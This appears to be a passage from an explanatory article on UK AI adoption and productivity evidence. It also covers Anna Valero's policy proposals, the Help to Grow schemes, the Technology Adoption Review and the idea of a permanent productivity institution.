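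Adoption in 2026 was also shallow. Firms mostly used AI to generate text, and administration was the most common purpose. Only 14% of businesses considered AI tools highly or critically important to their operations.

### Has AI raised productivity?

Half of the adopters in the government's survey said AI had modestly increased their productivity. Only 24% reported lower costs, while 64% had seen no immediate financial effect. Yotzov and colleagues' results look much worse, with 89% of executives reporting no effect on productivity.

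Part of the difference is that their 89% includes firms that don't use AI. But even if every executive who reported an effect worked at a firm that uses AI, they would make up only about 16% of executives at such firms, far fewer than half. The definition of productivity probably matters too, since Yotzov and colleagues asked about sales per employee. If AI saves an accountant two hours a week, the accountant may well feel more productive, but sales per employee rise only if the firm sells more or employs fewer people.

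Heaton reports that UK firms in the Bank of England's regular business survey thought AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years. The Bank's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, puts this at 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024, measured as output per worker.

At the Bank's rate, AI would account for roughly a tenth of the recent recovery, or 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the 2.8% rise in output per worker that Barbas and colleagues estimated for the seven quarters to mid-2026. The Bank attributes most of the recovery to weaker hiring. Firms stopped holding on to spare staff, and higher minimum wages and employer taxes reduced the number of low-paid jobs.

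Simple arithmetic shows how adoption can double while productivity barely moves. If all workers are equally productive to begin with, the national gain is roughly

*G* = *a* × *u* × *t* × *g*

where *a* is the share of workers whose firms use AI, *u* is the share of those workers who use it themselves, *t* is the share of their hours they spend using it, and *g* is how much more they produce in those hours. Suppose that *a* and *u* are both a half, and that AI raises output by a half while people are using it. For *t*, take the 1.5 hours a week that executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey spent using AI, which is 4% of a 37.5-hour week. Then *G* is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.04 × 0.5, or 0.5%.

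The other numbers are invented, so the match with the Bank's figure isn't evidence of anything. If every firm in this example adopted AI but used it just as lightly, the gain would still be only 1%. Adoption surveys mostly measure how many firms use AI, but the gain depends just as much on how intensively their staff use it. Time spent checking AI's work reduces *g*, and the J-curve can delay the gains.

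Industry data provide a check that doesn't rely on managers' opinions. In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, a post on the Bank's staff blog, Batten compared each industry's contribution to growth in UK output per hour in 2010-19 with its contribution in 2023-25. Industries with higher AI adoption tended to increase their contribution more, but adoption explained only about 10% of the variation and the link was not quite significant at the usual 5% level. Batten stresses that the link is a correlation. Finance adopted AI heavily but still reduced productivity growth.

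The clearest improvement was in industries that produce AI products and services. The contribution from computer programming and consultancy rose from 0.01 to 0.10 percentage points a year. The Bank's report describes a similar pattern in output, with new AI activity accounting for just under a fifth of UK economic growth since the start of 2026, mostly from developing and installing AI rather than using it. Batten points out that producers also gained before users in the computing boom.

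In *A portrait of AI adopters across countries*, Calvino and Fontanelli found that firms using AI tended to be more productive than other firms across 11 countries. But computing skills, fast digital infrastructure and other digital technologies appeared to play a critical role in this advantage.

British firms in the Bank's survey expect AI to raise annual productivity growth by about 0.9 percentage points for the next three years, at least four times its contribution so far. That comes to about 2.7% in total. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey the previous winter, American firms were the most optimistic among the four countries, and they expected only 2.25%.

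## How does Valero propose to speed up adoption, especially in smaller firms?

Valero makes her recommendations in a report for London's city government, in evidence to MPs and in a series of papers on growth policy. Most of them concern digital technology and management in general, with AI as one example. She doesn't argue that government should push every firm to adopt. When MPs asked her in March 2024 how to support promising industries, she said that in some cases the market might be working fine, and that government first had to understand what had gone wrong and then choose a remedy to fit (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2024).

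### Why not leave adoption to firms?

The Greater London Authority's *Innovation diffusion in London* (2020), which the consultancy Belmana wrote with Valero, Ralf Martin and Capucine Riom, explains why firms may not adopt useful technology, even though they should lose ground to rivals that do. Some owners don't know what a technology could do for them, and others can't find the money or the staff. Fierce competition can even discourage adoption, if a firm expects rivals to copy it before it recovers its costs.

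Valero and her co-authors give two more reasons for government to act. Wider adoption raises demand for new inventions, which may encourage more of them. Public bodies are also large customers, so what they buy affects which technologies spread.

A hypothetical hotel with 12 staff illustrates the obstacles. Its owner is considering an AI system that answers enquiries and suggests room prices. Licences cost £1,200 a year for three years, and installation, training and lost staff time cost another £9,000, for a total of £12,600. Before these costs, the system will earn the hotel an extra £6,000 a year, or £18,000 over the three years, if it suits the business, and nothing if it doesn't. The owner thinks the two outcomes are equally likely, so the expected return is £9,000, and decides not to buy the system because that is less than it costs.

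| Obstacle | At the hotel | Remedy | Why the market may not provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | The owner can't tell whether the system would work there | Demonstrations, independent advice, networks of similar firms | The first hotel to try it bears the risk, and its rivals learn from the result for free |
| Management | The owner thinks the hotel is well run but keeps poor records of enquiries and bookings | A leadership course with a mentor | Owners who don't see a weakness won't pay to correct it |
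| Finance | A bank won't lend £9,000 for software and training | Help with costs, loans secured on intangible assets | A lender can't repossess training if the hotel defaults |
| Staff skills | A newly trained receptionist may leave for a competitor | Publicly funded digital training | The competitor gets some of the benefit |

Valero has supported a version of each remedy. She backed networks and training in the London report and praised mentoring in her 2022 evidence to MPs. In a 2015 post on LSE's business blog, while she was a doctoral student, she argued for making it easier to use intangible assets as collateral, though she was writing about small innovative firms rather than hotels.

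In this example, a voucher for half the licence fees would save the owner £1,800, which isn't enough to change the decision. A voucher for half of all the costs would be enough, because the owner would then pay £6,300 to earn an expected £9,000. But suppose there are ten such hotels, and the system suits only five of them. With the larger voucher, all ten owners would buy systems that cost £126,000 in total, half of it paid by taxpayers, and earn £90,000, a loss of £36,000. If advisers told each owner correctly whether the system would suit them, only the right five would buy it. That would produce a gain of £27,000 before the cost of the advice, so the advice would be worth buying at up to £2,700 a hotel. Real advisers make mistakes, though, and a subsidy looks better if many other firms learn from the ten hotels.

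Offering good advice is also the best reply to the objection that many firms decline AI because it would not be profitable. Firms that are right about this have no reason to change their minds, and advice leaves them free to decline, whereas a large enough subsidy would pay them to adopt AI anyway.

### What Valero recommended for London, and what happened when she tried it

About 20% of London's employees worked in businesses that were less productive than the median firm in their sector, according to the report for the Greater London Authority. Valero and her co-authors calculated that London's productivity would be 2-5% higher if these businesses left this low-productivity tail. They were estimating the size of the gap, not forecasting what any policy could achieve.

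Their recommendations dealt mainly with skills and information. The mayor had just taken control of London's adult education budget, and they suggested using it to teach the skills that new technologies require, including management skills for small firms. They also recommended networks where firms and researchers share ideas, and places where firms can test a technology before relying on it. For construction, they proposed supporting joint research by large contractors and their suppliers, because small suppliers often can't finance new technology alone.

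They were cautious about vouchers. Earlier British schemes that helped firms buy advice or creative services had been reasonably successful, but it was hard to keep firms innovating once the voucher ran out.

Valero's own experience with a voucher was worse. She and her colleagues worked with the Greater London Authority on a project that offered small shops, restaurants and similar firms help to adopt established AI tools, such as chatbots and subscription marketing software. They had listed twelve possible barriers, from lack of information to resistance from employees, and hoped to find out which mattered most. But the team struggled to reach businesses and to get those it reached to attend, and "no one took up the voucher", Valero told MPs on the Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy Committee in May 2022 (*Oral evidence*, 2022).

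The timing may be partly to blame, since the project was running in February 2020, just before the pandemic shut many shops and restaurants. The project also can't show whether AI would have helped these firms, because none of them used the voucher to buy it. But it does show that a subsidy and free support are not always enough. Valero put much of the difficulty down to a lack of time, as busy owners can't easily stop to compare products that keep changing. The remedies in the table all depend on owners taking part.

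### Help to Grow

The government tried both training and vouchers nationally, through two schemes that Rishi Sunak, then Chancellor, announced in March 2021. *Help to Grow: Management* opened in May 2021 and *Help to Grow: Digital* in January 2022, according to Accountancy Today's *AAT gives evidence to BEIS Committee in bid to support small businesses*. The management scheme is a subsidised university course with a mentor and a group of fellow business leaders, for which firms paid £750. A minister told MPs it would support 30,000 small and medium-sized businesses, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th May 2021* (2021). The digital scheme offered vouchers of up to £5,000 for approved software.

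Valero welcomed both the management course and the digital scheme at the May 2022 hearing, but thought the course more promising because it covered the whole business and its participants could learn from each other. She called the digital scheme "quite narrow" and "quite light touch", and doubted that it would produce a step change.

The other witnesses' evidence supports her doubts. The voucher covered licences but not installation or training, which Tina McKenzie of the Federation of Small Businesses said made up most of the cost. Neil Ross of techUK, which represents technology companies, explained that software qualified only if customers could add it to an online basket at a listed price. Much business software is sold by quotation or through resellers, so firms could choose from only 25 products by five suppliers. The scheme also excluded firms with fewer than five employees, which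 make up over 90% of small businesses.

McKenzie reported a March 2022 survey in which 1.7% of small and medium-sized firms had used Help to Grow, with about 1.2% using each scheme. These figures presumably describe a narrower group than all 5.5 million UK businesses, such as the federation's members, because 1.2% of all businesses would be 66,000, and the management course was meant for 30,000. Take-up was low, but the digital scheme had been open for only two months.

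McKenzie wanted the schemes to admit the smallest firms, which she thought needed them most. Valero thought that helping very small firms can raise their owners' incomes, but that helping somewhat larger firms grow may do more for national productivity. She considered both aims worthwhile, so she suggested tailoring support to a firm's size and to whether it had not yet considered a technology, was exploring options or had already adopted something.

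After the hearing, the committee's chair, Darren Jones, asked the government to include installation and training costs, admit more suppliers and reduce the £750 fee. A voucher that covered those costs could have persuaded the owner of the invented hotel. But the government closed Help to Grow: Digital in February 2023, about a year after it opened, though the management course continued.

### Do these schemes work?

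Valero's main request in 2022 was for better evidence. She accepted that choosing participants at random might not be feasible, but argued that the programme could still test other things, such as which messages attract firms and which ways of teaching help them most. Only a big scheme can run such tests well. To be reasonably sure of detecting a rise in sign-ups from 2% to 3%, researchers would have to send each version of a letter to about 3,800 firms. A national programme can easily reach that many, but a local one like the London project can't. A UK government evidence review also recommends testing ways to raise take-up, and names both Help to Grow schemes.

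The official evaluation of the management course, by the research company Ipsos and the Institute for Employment Studies, had a different design. Ipsos' *Help to Grow*, a progress report on the summer of 2022, draws on surveys of business leaders who completed the course and of others who dropped out. It compares firms' results just after the course with those six months later. Surveys like these can show whether leaders changed how they run their firms, but not whether the course was the reason. Those who drop out may be the busiest, or their firms may be in trouble, so they are a poor guide to how the leaders who finished would have done without the course.

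Valero told MPs of stronger evidence from randomised trials in various countries, which she said had shown that firms become more productive when their management improves. She said there were similar results for technology. The trials support the aim of Help to Grow, but they can't show that a short course for British business owners improves management enough to matter.

A scheme can also look successful because it attracts firms that would have adopted anyway. The London report cites an early evaluation of the Advanced Manufacturing Supply Chain Initiative, which supported research, training and investment among manufacturers and their suppliers. About half of the relevant research would not have taken place without the scheme. If half of all £6,300 grants similarly went to firms that would have adopted anyway, the public would pay £12,600 for each extra adopter.

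Better targeting could reduce spending on firms that would adopt anyway. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, has started to target its Knowledge Transfer Partnerships, which bring university expertise into firms. It asks applicants about their productivity and favours those in the middle of the range, which have more to learn than the leaders and are likely to benefit. Valero's stages of adoption could also help schemes choose firms, since a firm that is already comparing products will probably buy one without help. But the firms least likely to adopt by themselves are also the hardest to recruit, as she found in London, so a scheme aimed at them will have to spend more on recruitment.

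### From her survey to the Industrial Strategy

In June 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published its Technology Adoption Review, led by Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, and Dave Smith, the National Technology Adviser. Much of its diagnosis comes from the 2024 survey by Valero and her colleagues. The review cites their findings that around 40% of firms saw a lack of management skills as a barrier to AI, a similar share named workforce skills, and lack of information was the most common barrier. More than a third said uncertainty about policy and regulation held back their use of digital technology in general.

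McLean and Smith were most enthusiastic about *Made Smarter Adoption*, a programme for manufacturers. It gives a firm an expert adviser and a plan for its digital technology, then matches part of the firm's spending with a grant. It also trains the firm's leaders, helps them reorganise work and provides digital interns. It therefore tackles information, management, finance and skills together, while Help to Grow: Digital dealt mainly with the price of software. If these four are complements, as Valero's research suggests, the combination should achieve more than the same money spent on any one of them.

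McLean and Smith wanted to expand the programme across England and adapt it for other industries, including professional services and the creative industries. Their case rests largely on praise from businesses, which may come disproportionately from firms that were already keen. They also called for "stronger and more consistent evaluation" of British programmes.

Expert advisers are also scarce. McLean and Smith suggested that an AI "Technology Navigator app" could give firms basic information and direct them to the right scheme. The Tony Blair Institute's *Rebooting the UK's tech diffusion ecosystem to drive growth* proposes a similar online tool, as well as vouchers for up to half the upfront costs of adoption. An app would be cheap to offer to every firm, but Valero's London project suggests that the owners who most need advice might not use it.

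For AI, McLean and Smith proposed:

- a network of adoption hubs to help firms in particular regions and industries
- an "Industrial Strategy AI Adoption Fund"
- training in AI for workers who are not specialists
- a research programme to monitor adoption, with an annual report for businesses.

The fund's name is a little misleading, because the fund would help promising firms in eight favoured sectors develop "cutting-edge AI solutions", which is closer to invention than to adoption. It would do little directly for the hypothetical hotel, though the hotel might eventually buy what those firms produce. The hubs are much closer to what Valero had recommended.

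The Industrial Strategy, published the same month, took up the expansion of Made Smarter Adoption, along with hubs to help manufacturers use robots. McLean and Smith say their work "directly informed" the strategy's plans for each sector. The government says Valero was extensively involved in the strategy but has not attributed any particular measure to her, so similarities between the strategy and her earlier proposals do not prove that she was responsible.

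By late 2026, the government was running regular surveys of AI adoption, as McLean and Smith had proposed, although the first had begun before their review came out. Adoption doubled between the first two surveys, but chatbots were spreading quickly anyway, so crediting the strategy would require evidence of how many new adopters had received any help.

### Can a new institution make policy last?

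Businesses told McLean and Smith that support schemes came and went so often that the system was confusing. Valero has criticised such instability for a decade. In her 2015 post, she wrote that the government had many sensible policies but needed to combine them in a clear growth strategy, or short-term concerns would take over. Valero and Van Reenen (2024) made a similar case in *Growth and productivity*, before the general election. According to LSE's summary of their analysis, *Urgent need for a lasting growth strategy to revive stagnant UK economy*, frequent policy changes had made public investment volatile and left businesses uncertain. Valero and Van Reenen called for a well-designed, lasting strategy.

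Valero's most distinctive proposal, developed with Bart van Ark of the Productivity Institute, is a permanent body to protect such a strategy from changes of government. In *A new UK policy institution* (2023), they argue that an institution devoted to growth and productivity would improve policy design, help policies survive and make difficult decisions easier for politicians. In *Could a new policy institution help solve the UK's productivity problem?* (2024), they add that past strategies lacked commitment and proper evaluation.

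When Valero presented the idea to MPs in March 2024, the Conservative Anthony Mangnall asked why an existing body, such as the Board of Trade, couldn't do the job. She replied that many organisations dealt with parts of the problem, but none had productivity as its main purpose. Skills, infrastructure and innovation all affect productivity, and they take longer to improve than most governments last. She and van Ark had also found that, unlike most of the countries they examined, the UK had no such body.

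Institutions meant to protect schemes from being short-lived can be short-lived themselves. A Conservative government created the Industrial Strategy Council and soon abandoned it. Valero and van Ark noted that Labour had proposed to revive the council and give it a basis in law, which would at least force a future government to ask Parliament before abolishing it. After winning the 2024 election, Labour set up an Industrial Strategy Advisory Council, but advising on one strategy is a narrower job than Valero and van Ark had in mind.

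Valero wants both stable policy and more experiments. These goals conflict somewhat, because experiments are useful only if government drops what fails. But firms mainly need a scheme's name, entry point and rules to stay the same. The scheme's managers can still test different letters, advisers and courses, as she suggested for Help to Grow, and a scheme that lasts ten years gives them time to measure the effects on productivity.
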